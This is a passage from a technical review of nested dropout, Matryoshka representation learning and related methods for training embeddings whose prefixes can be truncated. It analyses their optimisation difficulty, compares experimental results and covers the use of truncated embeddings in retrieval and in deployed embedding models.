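Summing K losses seems to require K reconstructions, but a linear decoder makes this unnecessary. Write dⱼ for column j of the decoder and zⱼ for latent j. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

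L = avg ‖x‖² − 2 Σⱼ w(j) · avg(zⱼ dⱼ·x) + Σᵢⱼ w(max(i, j)) · (dᵢ·dⱼ) · avg(zᵢzⱼ)

Latent j appears in a reconstruction with probability w(j), and latents i and j appear together whenever the later one does. When every w equals 1, the expanded loss is the ordinary reconstruction loss, so the only extra work is multiplying its terms by fixed weights. Oftadeh and colleagues conclude that the loss and its gradients have the same computational complexity as the ordinary ones. The expansion uses only the squared error and the linear decoder, so it also holds for a nonlinear encoder.

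Oftadeh and colleagues also prove that, for distinct eigenvalues, every local minimum of the summed loss is a global minimum, with the principal directions in order. If the decoder has full rank, the gradient is zero only when the decoder's columns are principal directions in some arrangement. Every arrangement except the right one is a saddle point, from which the loss decreases in some direction. In the two-latent example, swapping the components gives a saddle point, while the gradient is nonzero at the 45-degree rotation.

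In a test on synthetic data, the share of correctly placed directions rose to 100% with the summed loss and stayed at zero with the ordinary one. Training found nearly all the directions quickly but needed far more iterations for the last few. Oftadeh and colleagues attribute the delay to nearly equal eigenvalues, because a wrong rotation then raises the loss only slightly.

### Why the rotation comes last

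Nearly equal eigenvalues make the rotation harder to learn. Bao and colleagues show that learning it also gets slower as the code gets longer, even when the eigenvalues are well spread.

The direction of largest curvature in the loss limits the step size of gradient descent, since a larger step would overshoot there. Progress is then slow in the direction of smallest curvature. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest at the minimum. With a step size of one over the largest curvature, each step removes only a fraction 1/κ of the remaining error in the direction of smallest curvature. If κ is 1,000, reducing that error tenfold takes about 2,300 steps.

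Changing the scale of latent 1 without compensating in the decoder spoils every reconstruction, so the loss is steep in that direction. Rotating two latents affects only the prefixes that contain one and not the other, so the loss is much flatter. Bao and colleagues bound both curvatures for deterministic nested dropout. Together, their bounds imply that for any pair i < j the condition number is at least

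8λ₁ / [(w(i) − w(j)) · (λᵢ − λⱼ)]

For the two-latent example with eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1 and equal weights, this is already 8·5 / (½·2) = 40.

A longer code has more neighbouring pairs, but they have to share the same limited differences. The weight differences of the K − 1 pairs add up to less than 1, and their eigenvalue differences add up to λ₁ − λ_K. Some pair must therefore have a small product of the two. Even with the best possible schedule, the condition number is at least

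8λ₁(K − 1)² / (λ₁ − λ_K)

This is at least 8(K − 1)², which is 2,888 for 20 latents and 78,408 for 100. Choosing the best schedule also requires knowing the eigenvalues in advance.

A poor schedule can be much worse than this bound. Suppose a code has 100 latents and the last two eigenvalues differ by 1% of λ₁. The pair formula then gives at least 80,000 for the uniform schedule and about 240 million for the geometric one with ρ = 0.9. The latents that receive the least training signal are therefore also the hardest to put in order.

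### Unequal weight penalties

The same slowness appears in a method that doesn't truncate the code. Kunin and colleagues showed that when all latents share one weight penalty, they can still be rotated at the optimum without changing the loss. Bao and colleagues instead give each latent its own penalty, smallest for latent 1 and increasing along the code. The loss is then lowest when the direction with the most variance is in the least penalised latent. They prove that the global minima are the principal directions in order, up to sign and slightly shrunk, and that there are no other local minima. The largest penalty must be smaller than λ_K, because otherwise the loss is lower without the last component.

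All the penalties must therefore fit between zero and λ_K, which leaves little room to make them different. Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the condition number here too:

2(K − 1)(λ₁ − λ_K) · [(λ₂ − λ_K) + … + (λ_{K−1} − λ_K)] / (λ₁λ_K)

If the eigenvalues are the whole numbers from K down to 1, this lower bound is 583 for 10 latents and 6,173 for 20. For nested dropout, the lower bounds are 720 and 3,040. We can't tell from lower bounds alone which method is faster, but the bounds for both methods grow quickly with the length of the code.

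For two latents, Bao and colleagues plot the loss against the scale of the code and its rotation angle. The low values form a narrow circular valley. Training first reaches the valley, where the subspace is right, and then moves slowly around it towards the right angle.

They also used the known eigenvalues of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to compute the penalties that minimise the condition number. Although these penalties are good near the optimum, they slowed the initial phase of training considerably.

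### Adding the rotation to the update

The ordered solution isn't inherently hard to find, because once a linear autoencoder has the right subspace, a singular value decomposition of the small latent space recovers the directions in one step. Bao and colleagues proposed the rotation augmented gradient to do the same iteratively.

Each step takes the ordinary gradient of the unweighted reconstruction loss and adds a small rotation of the code, computed from the products zᵢzⱼ summed over the data. If two latents are correlated, the step rotates them to reduce the correlation, provided the earlier one already has the larger variance. The decoder rotates the opposite way, so to first order the reconstruction doesn't change. This separates finding the subspace from finding the axes within it.

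Near the ordered solution, the correlation between latents i and j shrinks at a rate proportional to λᵢ − λⱼ. This rate does not depend on the weight difference w(i) − w(j), which slows nested dropout further. Nearly equal eigenvalues still make convergence slow, since the smallest gap sets the overall rate. Bao and colleagues prove this rate for infinitesimally small steps.

The method is closely related to the Generalized Hebbian Algorithm, which Sanger introduced in 1989 to find the eigenvectors of the input's correlation matrix one after another. Sanger's update changes the reconstruction while it separates the latents. The new method adds a term that prevents this, but its update isn't the gradient of any loss function, so it can't just replace the loss in an existing training program. Bao and colleagues also note that it doesn't work directly with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the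 step size of each weight separately.

### What the experiments measured

Bao and colleagues compared these methods on the 60,000 MNIST training images, using 20 latents and computing each gradient from the full data set. They tracked the distance between the decoder's span and the principal subspace, and a second distance based on how well the decoder columns align with the principal directions. To compute the second, they took the squared cosine of the angle between each principal direction and its closest decoder column, averaged these values and subtracted the average from 1.

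Training with a single penalty for all latents never aligned the axes. Under gradient descent with momentum, the two ordering objectives aligned them slowly, with unequal penalties the slower of the two, and the rotation augmented gradient aligned them faster. Adam sped up the ordering objectives considerably. Batches of 1,000 and 100 images gave similar but noisier results.

To test the effect of code length, they used 5,000 synthetic points with 1,000 dimensions and varied the code from 2 to 500 latents. They counted the passes over the data needed to reach an alignment distance of 0.3. This target is lenient, since it can be met with every direction still about 33 degrees from its closest column. When trained with momentum, deterministic nested dropout and unequal penalties both scaled poorly compared with the rotation augmented gradient. Adam helped at moderate lengths, but with long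 codes both objectives still failed to reach the target within 50,000 passes.

These experiments support the predicted trend, but only for linear autoencoders. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that the trend carries over to networks used in practice, and one of them called the regularisation schemes somewhat artificial. Bao and colleagues measured the distance to the ordered solution, but deep networks usually have no known ordered solution to measure against.

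The training loss is a poor substitute for that measurement. Swapping components 50 and 51 in a 100-latent code trained with ρ = 0.9 leaves the ordinary reconstruction loss unchanged and raises the nested loss by only 0.0006 times the difference between their eigenvalues. The loss curve may therefore level off when training has found the subspace but not the order of the components. The unweighted loss of the 50-latent prefix is more informative because it rises by the full difference.

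The alignment distance matches each principal direction with the closest decoder column, whatever that column's position, so the correct components get a perfect score even in the wrong order. To check the order, Bao and colleagues plotted the dot product of every principal direction with every decoder column, which gives a diagonal pattern only when each component is in its own position.

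## Training truncatable embeddings with Matryoshka representation learning

Designers of embedding networks have no known ordered solution to compare against, so they judge a truncated code by how well it performs. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) started from the resources needed to use embeddings. A search system computes an item's embedding once but compares it with others many times, and both the storage and the computation per comparison grow with the number of coordinates.

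An engineer who needs several embedding lengths can train a separate network for each, but then every item must pass through every network and the system must store every result. Compressing finished embeddings takes fewer resources but loses accuracy at short lengths. Kusupati and colleagues trained a single embedding whose prefixes each work as an embedding, and named the method after Russian nesting dolls.

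### One loss for each prefix

The main example in "Matryoshka Representation Learning" is ResNet50, an image network that turns a picture into a vector z of 2,048 numbers. An ordinary classifier multiplies z by a matrix W to get one score per class. The cross-entropy loss is high when the correct class gets a low probability.

Matryoshka representation learning (MRL) starts with a set M of prefix lengths. The usual choice is to halve the full length repeatedly until the prefix is too short to be useful, which for ResNet50 gives nine lengths: 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 2,048. Each length m has its own classifier W(m), which sees only the first m coordinates. The training loss adds up the nine classification losses:

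L = Σ c(m) · avg ℓ(W(m)z₁:ₘ, y), summed over the lengths m in M

Here z₁:ₘ is the prefix, y is the correct label, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and c(m) is a weight, which Kusupati and colleagues set to 1 for every length. One pass through the network produces z, and all nine losses use it, so the extra computation in training comes only from the classifiers. To shorten the embedding later, a user just keeps the first m entries of the vector.

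Nested dropout samples one cut-off per example from all possible lengths, while MRL sums the loss over a few fixed lengths, so the choice of length adds no sampling noise. The first 8 coordinates contribute to all nine losses and the last 1,024 to only one. In terms of the earlier weights w(j), dividing these counts by nine gives 1 for the first block, 8/9 for the next and 1/9 for the last. Late coordinates therefore still get a reasonable training signal, whereas under nested dropout with ρ = 0.9, coordinate 1,025 would survive about one draw in 10⁴⁷.

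Using few lengths also reduces the total number of classifier weights. For 1,000 classes, the nine classifiers have about 4.1 million weights, whereas separate classifiers for all 2,048 lengths would have 2.1 billion in total.

The method also works with other losses. Contrastive training truncates both embeddings in a pair to the same number of dimensions before the loss compares them. If the loss requires unit vectors, Kusupati and colleagues recommend rescaling each prefix separately, because truncation reduces the norm by an amount that varies between items. They also used the method to train BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words.

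### Separate and tied classifiers

Kusupati and colleagues also describe an efficient variant, MRL-E, in which all the prefixes share one classifier matrix, W. The classifier for length m is the first m columns of W. Sharing the matrix halves the number of classifier weights, which matters when there are very many classes.

Tying the classifiers also changes how much of the code the loss can determine. With tied classifiers, the difference between the class scores at lengths 16 and 8 depends only on the block of coordinates 9 to 16. Coordinates can therefore mix within a block but not across blocks, as in block training of a linear code.

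Separate classifiers, like separate decoders for an autoencoder, can subtract earlier coordinates from later ones, so later blocks may contain any amount of the earlier coordinates. In the earlier example with eight latents and lengths 2, 4 and 8, separate classifiers leave 44 entries of the mixing matrix free, compared with 24 for tied classifiers. For ResNet50's nine lengths, the mixing matrix has 4.2 million entries, of which tied classifiers leave about a third free and separate classifiers about two thirds.

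These counts include only the constraints from the loss, and the network can add others. For example, ResNet50's final features can't be negative, which rules out many mixtures. Still, standard MRL constrains individual coordinates less than nested dropout does, because it skips most lengths and uses separate classifiers. A contrastive loss has no classifier and recovers only a span, so its nested version lets the coordinates rotate freely within each block.

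### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. For comparison, Kusupati and colleagues trained a separate ResNet50 for each of the nine lengths, with the same settings. They also shortened the embeddings of the ordinary 2,048-coordinate network by keeping the first coordinates or by projecting onto the leading directions of a singular value decomposition (SVD), which is essentially principal component analysis.

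The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy in per cent. Each validation image gets the label of the training image with the closest embedding, so this test needs no classifier.

| Coordinates | Separate networks | MRL | MRL-E | Ordinary network, SVD | Ordinary network, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 19.1 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 12.1 |
| 64 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 49.9 |
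| 256 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| 1,024 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| 2,048 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 |

With the trained classifiers, MRL reached 66.6% accuracy at 8 coordinates, against 65.3% for the separate network. At full length, MRL reached 76.8% and the separate network 76.9%. Nesting therefore had almost no effect on full-length accuracy, as in the linear case, although no theorem guarantees this for a deep classifier.

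MRL beat networks trained for a single length, which is a little surprising. If those networks had reached the lowest possible loss for their length, nesting could at best have matched it. They must have stopped short of that loss or generalised less well to new images. One possible reason is that the losses on longer prefixes help the shared layers learn features that are hard to learn through an 8-number bottleneck. Kusupati and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the expense, and sampling error on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, so only the larger differences mean much.

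Tied classifiers did noticeably worse at the shortest length. MRL-E classified 56.7% of images correctly at 8 coordinates, almost 9 points below the separate network, but came within one point of it from 16 coordinates upwards. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy at 8 coordinates was only 1.5 points lower. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the shared classifier, whose first eight columns are used at all nine lengths. The prefix losses seem to compete here, unlike in a linear autoencoder, where sharing a decoder does not increase the error because the best solutions are nested.

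For BERT, separate models beat MRL at all seven lengths, but by at most 0.54 points. For two larger vision models, Kusupati and colleagues trained only the full-length baseline and truncated it. At 12 coordinates, MRL raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 27% to 54% for a model trained on 300 million labelled images, and from 12% to 44% for ALIGN, which learns from images and captions. At the full 768 coordinates, MRL lowered both models' accuracy by about a quarter of a point or less.

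MRL embeddings also work at lengths not used in training. With 12 coordinates, the ResNet50 embedding had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 65.9%, between its scores at 8 and 16. This is useful in practice but doesn't show that the coordinates within a block are in order, because half of a block would carry some of its information even if the block had been rotated arbitrarily. Comparing the first half of each block with its second half would be a better test.

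Kusupati and colleagues also used the nested classifiers as a cascade. The system first classifies an image from 8 coordinates, then doubles the length until the probability of the most likely class passes a threshold. It reached 76.3% accuracy with about 37 coordinates on average, matching a separate 512-coordinate network, so the paper claims a 14-fold reduction. If we count the coordinates used by every classifier along the way, the average is 62 and the reduction is about eightfold. The reduction is large partly because the separate networks gained only 0.9 points of accuracy between 64 and 512 coordinates. Every image still has to pass through all of ResNet50, so the cascade saves work only in the final classification.

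### Nested training against principal components

In the table, MRL's advantage over SVD is 43 points at 8 coordinates and 3 points at 64, and it disappears at 256. With trained classifiers, SVD overtakes MRL at 512 coordinates, by 0.13 points. Someone who only needs to cut embeddings from 2,048 coordinates to 512 could therefore rotate the finished embeddings and truncate them, without retraining anything.

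SVD does worse than MRL at short lengths because it is limited to directions that the network has already made useful. Suppose an ordinary network places the centres of 1,000 classes at equal distances from one another. The centres then vary equally in 999 directions, and any eight of them contain only 0.8% of the variance. Rotating the embedding can't help, because no eight directions are better than any others. The network has to rearrange the classes so that eight numbers can tell them apart. MRL can do this because the loss on the first eight coordinates changes every layer. A real embedding is less symmetric, as SVD's 67% with 64 coordinates shows, but SVD still can't rearrange the classes.

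The classifier results make SVD look weaker than it is at short lengths, because Kusupati and colleagues applied SVD to the trained classifier's weight matrix and did not fit a new classifier afterwards. Accuracy at 8 coordinates was 2.3%, compared with 4.6% for a new classifier fitted to randomly selected coordinates. A fairer baseline would fit a new classifier to the leading principal components. The nearest-neighbour comparison doesn't have this problem.

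Varıcı and colleagues also found that joint nesting did better than Rayleigh-Ritz on ImageNette, but they used a much smaller data set and a contrastive loss.

### What the order of an embedding means

Kusupati and colleagues describe the information in the embedding as ordered from coarse to fine. When they grouped the ImageNet classes into 31 broader categories, shortening the embedding reduced accuracy much less than it did with the original classes. A classifier using the shortest prefix often confused two kinds of snake but still identified the image as a snake. The separately trained short networks showed the same pattern, so it results from the code's short length and does not depend on the code being part of a longer one.

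Later coordinates also don't always refine the earlier ones. Some images were classified correctly from a short prefix but incorrectly from a longer one, and an oracle that chose the best length for each image would gain up to 4.6 points of accuracy. In a principal component code, by contrast, each added component reduces the reconstruction error for every input or leaves it unchanged.

The training choices also matter more than in the linear case. Kusupati and colleagues found that prefix lengths that double at each step worked better than evenly spaced ones, that starting with a very short prefix worked poorly, and that weighting the lengths differently could improve short prefixes without hurting long ones.

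Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er examine the meaning of the order in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*. They compare two objectives for which classical methods supply the expected directions. With squared reconstruction error, these are the principal components. With the Fisher criterion, they are the discriminant directions, which separate labelled classes best. For a direction v, the Fisher ratio is

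J(v) = (variance of the class means along v) / (average variance within the classes along v)

They built a synthetic data set in which ranking dimensions by the Fisher criterion gives a different order from ranking them by principal component analysis. It has 10,000 points in 20 classes and 69 dimensions. Fifty dimensions contain noise unrelated to the classes, and the noisiest has a variance of 25. The other 19 contain the class information. In the most informative dimension, the class means have a variance of 0.05 and each class has a variance of 0.01, so the Fisher ratio is 5 and the Fisher criterion puts this dimension first. Its total variance is only 0.06, so principal component analysis puts it about 30th, after the 29 noisiest dimensions.

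With squared error, full-prefix training produced directions that matched the principal components almost perfectly on both this data set and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The match was slightly worse for late components, whose eigenvalues are small and close together. Block training reached the right subspaces only at the lengths it trained on, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Fashion-MNIST, and deviated from them at the lengths in between.

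This agrees with the theory of block training, but some of the difference could come from a constraint that Talukder and colleagues applied to full-prefix training and not to block training. After every step of full-prefix training, they restored the decoder's columns to perpendicular unit vectors.

With the Fisher loss, full-prefix training again matched the expected directions almost perfectly on synthetic data. On Fashion-MNIST, every method aligned poorly, and both nested losses levelled off at worse values than the unordered loss did. Talukder and colleagues attribute this to the Fisher loss not being convex, which makes it harder to optimise.

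The theory for the Fisher case also has a gap. The Fisher loss of a prefix depends only on the span of its directions, so adding a multiple of the first direction to the second leaves every prefix loss unchanged, just as it does when an autoencoder has a separate decoder for each length. Full-prefix training therefore fixes the first direction and the nested subspaces, but not the later directions individually. Something else must have helped select them in the synthetic test. Weight decay and the small constant that stabilises the loss are candidates, since both depend on more than the span.

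In a final experiment, Talukder and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with a 16-number code to classify MNIST digits. They compared full-prefix training with a penalty on the size of each latent, which was heavier for latents later in the code. Full-prefix training came close to its final accuracy with about three coordinates, while the penalty needed about six. The researchers also measured how accurately each coordinate alone could separate the digits. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the coordinate's average size was 0.956 for full-prefix training and 0.850 for the penalty.

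So the size of a coordinate was a good guide to its usefulness in this network. However, the accuracy comparison favours full-prefix training, because it truncates each network's own classifier and only full-prefix training had prepared the classifier for truncation. The networks were also far smaller than deployed embedding models. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that the order of the coordinates depends on the training objective, but they don't establish that a large contrastive model has identifiable coordinates.

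### Competing gradients

More recent work tries to improve the short prefixes, and some of the problems it identifies involve the mechanism that creates the order. *SMEC* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of text and product search at the online retailer Taobao and Tmall, points out that losses based on cosine similarity give short prefixes unusually large gradients. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so changing one coordinate has more effect when the vectors have few coordinates.

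For example, suppose training uses the full vector, its first half and its first quarter, and the squared length of each prefix is proportional to its number of coordinates. The gradients from the three losses then have relative sizes 1, 2 and 4 on the coordinates in their prefixes. If the gradients point the same way, they add up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in the first quarter of the vector, 1 + 2 = 3 in the second quarter and 1 in the remaining half. Without the division by length, the totals would be 3, 2 and 1.

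Unequal weights give a linear code its order, but Zhang and colleagues regard the extra imbalance as a source of noise. They measured gradient variances several times higher for MRL than for their alternative, which trains one length at a time. Their method halves the embedding, trains the shorter version until it converges, freezes the result and halves again.

This goes in the opposite direction to unit sweeping, which starts with the first latent and works outwards. If the best solutions are nested, both directions can lead to the same code. Otherwise the direction matters. In the depot example, the best pair of depots is at kilometres 0 and 7.5. Keeping only one of them gives a cost of at least 68.75, whereas the best single depot has a cost of 50.

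SMEC also learns which coordinates to keep at each halving, instead of always keeping the first half. In addition, it stores embeddings from earlier batches, finds the ones most similar to the current items, and trains the shortened embeddings to reproduce the similarities between the full embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts on eight data sets from BEIR, a collection of text search tasks. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

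| Method | 64 coordinates | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRL | 0.373 | 0.453 | 0.480 | 0.521 |
| MRL with one-at-a-time training | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.490 | 0.528 |
| MRL with learned selection | 0.377 | 0.458 | 0.486 | 0.525 |
| MRL with stored embeddings | 0.378 | 0.458 | 0.485 | 0.526 |
| SMEC (all three) | 0.405 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

One-at-a-time training helped more than any other single part, but it accounts for less than a third of the full gain at 128 coordinates. This suggests that uneven gradients are a fairly small part of the problem.

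Zhang and colleagues also checked whether truncation keeps the most important coordinates. They ranked the coordinates of a 3,072-dimensional text embedding by how much removing each one changed the similarity scores. The first 1,536 coordinates included 50.3% of the 1,536 most important ones, compared with 50% for a random choice and 94.3% for learned selection. The first 256 included 17.4% of the top 256, compared with 8.3% for a random choice and 83.6% for learned selection.

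They conclude that a coordinate's importance does not correlate strongly with its position. But they ranked the coordinates of LLM2Vec, a model whose training was not nested, so there was little reason to expect the coordinates to be in order of importance. The result is a good argument against truncating an ordinary embedding, but it provides little evidence about embeddings trained with MRL from the start.

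### Weak and redundant prefixes

Phung, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MIPIC*, argue that MRL supervises the output at each length but not how the network arranges information internally. At several layers, they therefore train each prefix to give the words of a sentence the same relative importance as the full vector does, and to reproduce the full vector's pattern of similarities among the most important words, with more words included for longer prefixes. They also use deeper layers to train earlier ones, so that information useful for the task appears sooner in the network.

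Phung and colleagues compare the similarity patterns using centered kernel alignment, a measure that doesn't change when either set of vectors is rotated. A prefix can therefore copy the geometry of the full vector without matching it coordinate by coordinate. They report competitive results at full length and clear gains at the shortest lengths on models ranging from a six-layer TinyBERT to Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model.

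Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *MIC*, attribute weak prefixes to two kinds of waste. A prefix may duplicate information already in the rest of the vector, and a few of its coordinates may dominate the similarity scores. To reduce duplication, they penalise any correlation above 0.1 between a coordinate in the prefix and one outside it, and add a penalty that stops the coordinates from shrinking to zero. They address domination by penalising unequal variances within the prefix and pushing the embeddings to spread evenly over the sphere.

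Their largest reported gain over MRL with BERT is on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. The classification score (F1) rose from 46.4 to 59.5 with 16 coordinates, but only from 88.4 to 89.6 with all 768. At 16 coordinates, each remedy alone added about 3 points, while combining them added about 13. The scores are averages over three training runs.

The 13-point gain is not typical, since other tasks improved less and some got worse. With the same BERT model on TweetEval, a set of tweet classification tasks, the score rose by 0.2 points at 16 coordinates but fell from 60.5 to 57.5 at 32. With TinyBERT, the gain on Banking77 at 16 coordinates was 3.5 points.

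The penalty on unequal variances also conflicts with ordering coordinates by variance. In a linear autoencoder, the penalty would be harmless because the decoder can undo any rescaling of the latents, so the principal components can stay in order. An embedding compared by cosine similarity has no decoder, so a coordinate's variance determines how much it counts. If a prefix's coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotation does not change their covariance, as in the linear example with tied eigenvalues. The penalty can therefore make a short embedding more useful while leaving less evidence of which coordinate should come first.

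## Truncating codes in retrieval and in deployed embedding models

Rippel and colleagues designed nested dropout partly for search. Comparing a query with every item in a database takes time proportional to both the number of items and the length of their codes, so fast search in 2014 usually required short codes or a small database. With an ordered code, a search can rule out most items after reading a few bits.

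### A search tree over ordered bits

For retrieval, Rippel and colleagues turned each latent into a bit by comparing it with a threshold. They set the threshold so that the bit equals 1 for a fixed share of inputs, 20% in their image network. They then sorted the database into a binary tree, in which an item's first bit decides its branch at the root, its second bit the next branch, and so on. A query follows its own bits down the tree until fewer than R items share its path, and the search returns the items that shared its path one step earlier.

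The number of bits a query reads depends on the size of the database, not on the length of the code. If the bits are independent, a query over N items reads roughly log₂(N/R)/H bits, where H is the information in each bit. With a million items and R = 32, that is about 15 bits if each bit splits the data evenly (H = 1) and about 21 with the 20% threshold (H = 0.72).

In a timing test with a million 2,048-bit codes, an average query took 200 microseconds, about 15,000 times faster than scanning the whole list. Semantic hashing, an alternative method, looks up every code within a few bit flips of the query. About 2.1 million codes lie within two flips of a 2,048-bit query, so searching even that far would mean checking more addresses than the database has items.

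The tree is fast because the early bits are decisive, but this also means that two nearly identical images that differ in bit 1 end up in different halves of the tree, even if the other 2,047 bits agree. Rippel and colleagues therefore penalised codes that changed when they slightly perturbed the input, and found that retrieval improved. The experiment is good evidence that retrieval is fast but weak evidence that it is accurate, since they illustrate the quality of the results with example images and concede that their unsupervised codes did not compete with the best supervised methods.

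### Compression at any length

Rippel and colleagues also tested ordered codes for compression in the same paper. They trained an autoencoder with a 1,024-bit code on CIFAR-10, whose images take 24,576 bits each, and reconstructed the images from 16, 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 bits. They compared the errors with those of an ordinary autoencoder, which they truncated either by keeping the first units or by ranking the units with Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method that estimates how much each unit affects the error.

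Ranking units after training can improve their order but can't change what each unit encodes. If training has mixed two principal components equally, as in the 45-degree rotation, neither latent is a better first choice.

The comparison also included JPEG, but that result means little because, as Rippel and colleagues point out, JPEG relies on properties of natural photographs that 32 × 32 pixel images have lost. They call ordered codes a promising route to adaptive compression, and a test on such small images can't support a much stronger claim.

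### Truncating, rescaling and re-ranking

Current search systems mostly use real-valued embeddings and compare them by cosine similarity. With a truncatable model, an engineer can search in four steps:

1. Embed every document once and store the full vectors.
2. Keep the first m coordinates of each vector and divide them by their length, so that the prefix is again a unit vector.
3. Shorten and rescale the query in the same way, and find the few hundred documents with the most similar prefixes.
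4. Re-rank those documents using the full vectors.

Rescaling matters because search software often computes just the dot product, which equals the cosine similarity only for unit vectors. Suppose the query's prefix is (1, 0), and two documents have the prefixes (0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6). Their dot products with the query are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second document ranks first, even though its prefix is 45 degrees from the query's and the first document's is only 11 degrees away. After rescaling, the dot products are 0.98 and 0.71, so the first document ranks first.

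If the truncated document vectors are not rescaled, the search favours documents whose vectors have much of their length in the first m coordinates. Rescaling the query multiplies all of its scores by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking, but it matters if the system discards results below a fixed similarity.

Storage is the main reason to truncate. Stored as 32-bit floats (4 bytes each), the vectors for 10 million documents take about 123 GB with 3,072 coordinates per document and about 10 GB with 256. A two-stage system that re-ranks with the full vectors must still store them, so it saves fast memory but not total storage. It can keep the 10 GB index in memory and the 123 GB on disk, because re-ranking 200 documents reads only about 2.5 MB per query.

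Storing each coordinate as an 8-bit integer reduces the size by another factor of four, to about 2.6 GB in this example. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) reports that combining truncation with 8-bit integers is effective and needs no fitted projection or trained codebook. It does not claim that truncation beats principal component analysis at the same size. Running time fell by far less than storage. In a single measurement with 128 coordinates and 8-bit integers, whole benchmark tasks ran 12% faster.

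### Theoretical and measured speed-ups

Kusupati and colleagues tested two-stage search on images and counted a result as correct if it belonged to the query's class. On ImageNet-1K, with about 1.3 million images to search, they chose 200 candidates using the first 16 coordinates and re-ranked them with all 2,048. This was as accurate as a full-length search. On ImageNet-4K, which they assembled for the test from 4.2 million images in 4,202 classes, the first stage needed 64 coordinates to match that accuracy.

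| Data set | Coordinates in the first stage | Theoretical speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 16 | 128× | 14× |
| ImageNet-4K | 64 | 32× | 6× |

The theoretical figures are ratios of arithmetic operations when the system compares the query with every item, so they equal 2,048/16 and 2,048/64. Re-ranking adds only about 0.4 million operations, compared with 2.6 billion for a full-length search of ImageNet-1K. For the measured figures, Kusupati and colleagues used HNSW, a graph index that finds approximate nearest neighbours while visiting only a small part of the database. Following links through the graph takes time regardless of vector length, which probably explains much of the gap between the theoretical and measured figures.

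The theoretical count also leaves out the operations needed to embed the query, which are about 4 billion per image for ResNet50. If we include them, the total for ImageNet-1K falls from 6.6 billion to about 4 billion, a factor of 1.6, and for ImageNet-4K the factor is about 3. The reduction grows with the database, because a bigger database adds operations to the search but not to the embedding.

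Using class labels to judge correctness makes this an easy test for the first stage. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 images per class and any of them counts as a correct answer, so the shortlist can omit most of them and still have enough to fill the top ten with correct answers. If only one document answers the query, re-ranking can't recover it if the shortlist omits it.

An engineer also has to choose the length of the short prefix. Funnel retrieval, a variant in the same paper, makes this choice matter less by lengthening the prefix in stages. It picks 200 candidates using 16 coordinates, keeps 100 of them using 32, keeps 50 using 64, and continues until 10 remain, which it ranks using the full vector. Kusupati and colleagues report that it is almost as accurate as a full-length search, with a theoretical speed-up of about 128 times on ImageNet-1K.

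### Embedding models that support truncation

OpenAI began offering truncatable text embeddings in January 2024, and many other developers have since done the same. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which embeds text, images, audio and video, returns vectors of 3,072 numbers by default. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes additional training losses on the first 768 and the first 1,536 of these numbers. Users can request a shorter vector with the `output_dimensionality` parameter, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* product page.

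EmbeddingGemma 2, a much smaller open model from Google, produces embeddings with 768 coordinates that can be truncated to 512, 256 or 128. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, also used truncation to train the model. In the early stages, they trained it to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, which they cut to 768 coordinates instead of training a projection between the two models.

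IBM's 311-million-parameter Granite model produces embeddings with 768 coordinates, and *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) lists 512, 384, 256 and 128 as shorter options. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding also supports truncation. In July 2025, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding ranked first among models of up to a billion parameters on MTEB, a large collection of text embedding tests.

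The table shows the percentage of the full-length score that remained after truncation. The EmbeddingGemma 2 scores are averages over 12 code search tasks and over 78 tasks with images, video and visual documents such as slides. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) tests a search model for code written on a business software platform, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) truncates embeddings from the open text model BGE-M3.

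| Model and task | Full length | 512 coordinates | 256 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2, code | 768 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 90.7 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, images, video and documents | 768 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |
| 1C:Enterprise code search | 768 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| BGE-M3, text search | 1,024 | 98.9 | 90.3 | 74.0 |

WeChat's 2-billion-parameter model does better when truncated to 256 of its 2,048 coordinates. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports that it kept 98.7% of its full-length score on both images and video.

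A high percentage at these lengths doesn't by itself show that nested training worked, because the ordinary ResNet50 that Kusupati and colleagues truncated also kept 92% of its nearest-neighbour accuracy at 256 of 2,048 coordinates. That network fell far behind the nested one only at shorter lengths, so short prefixes are a much better test.

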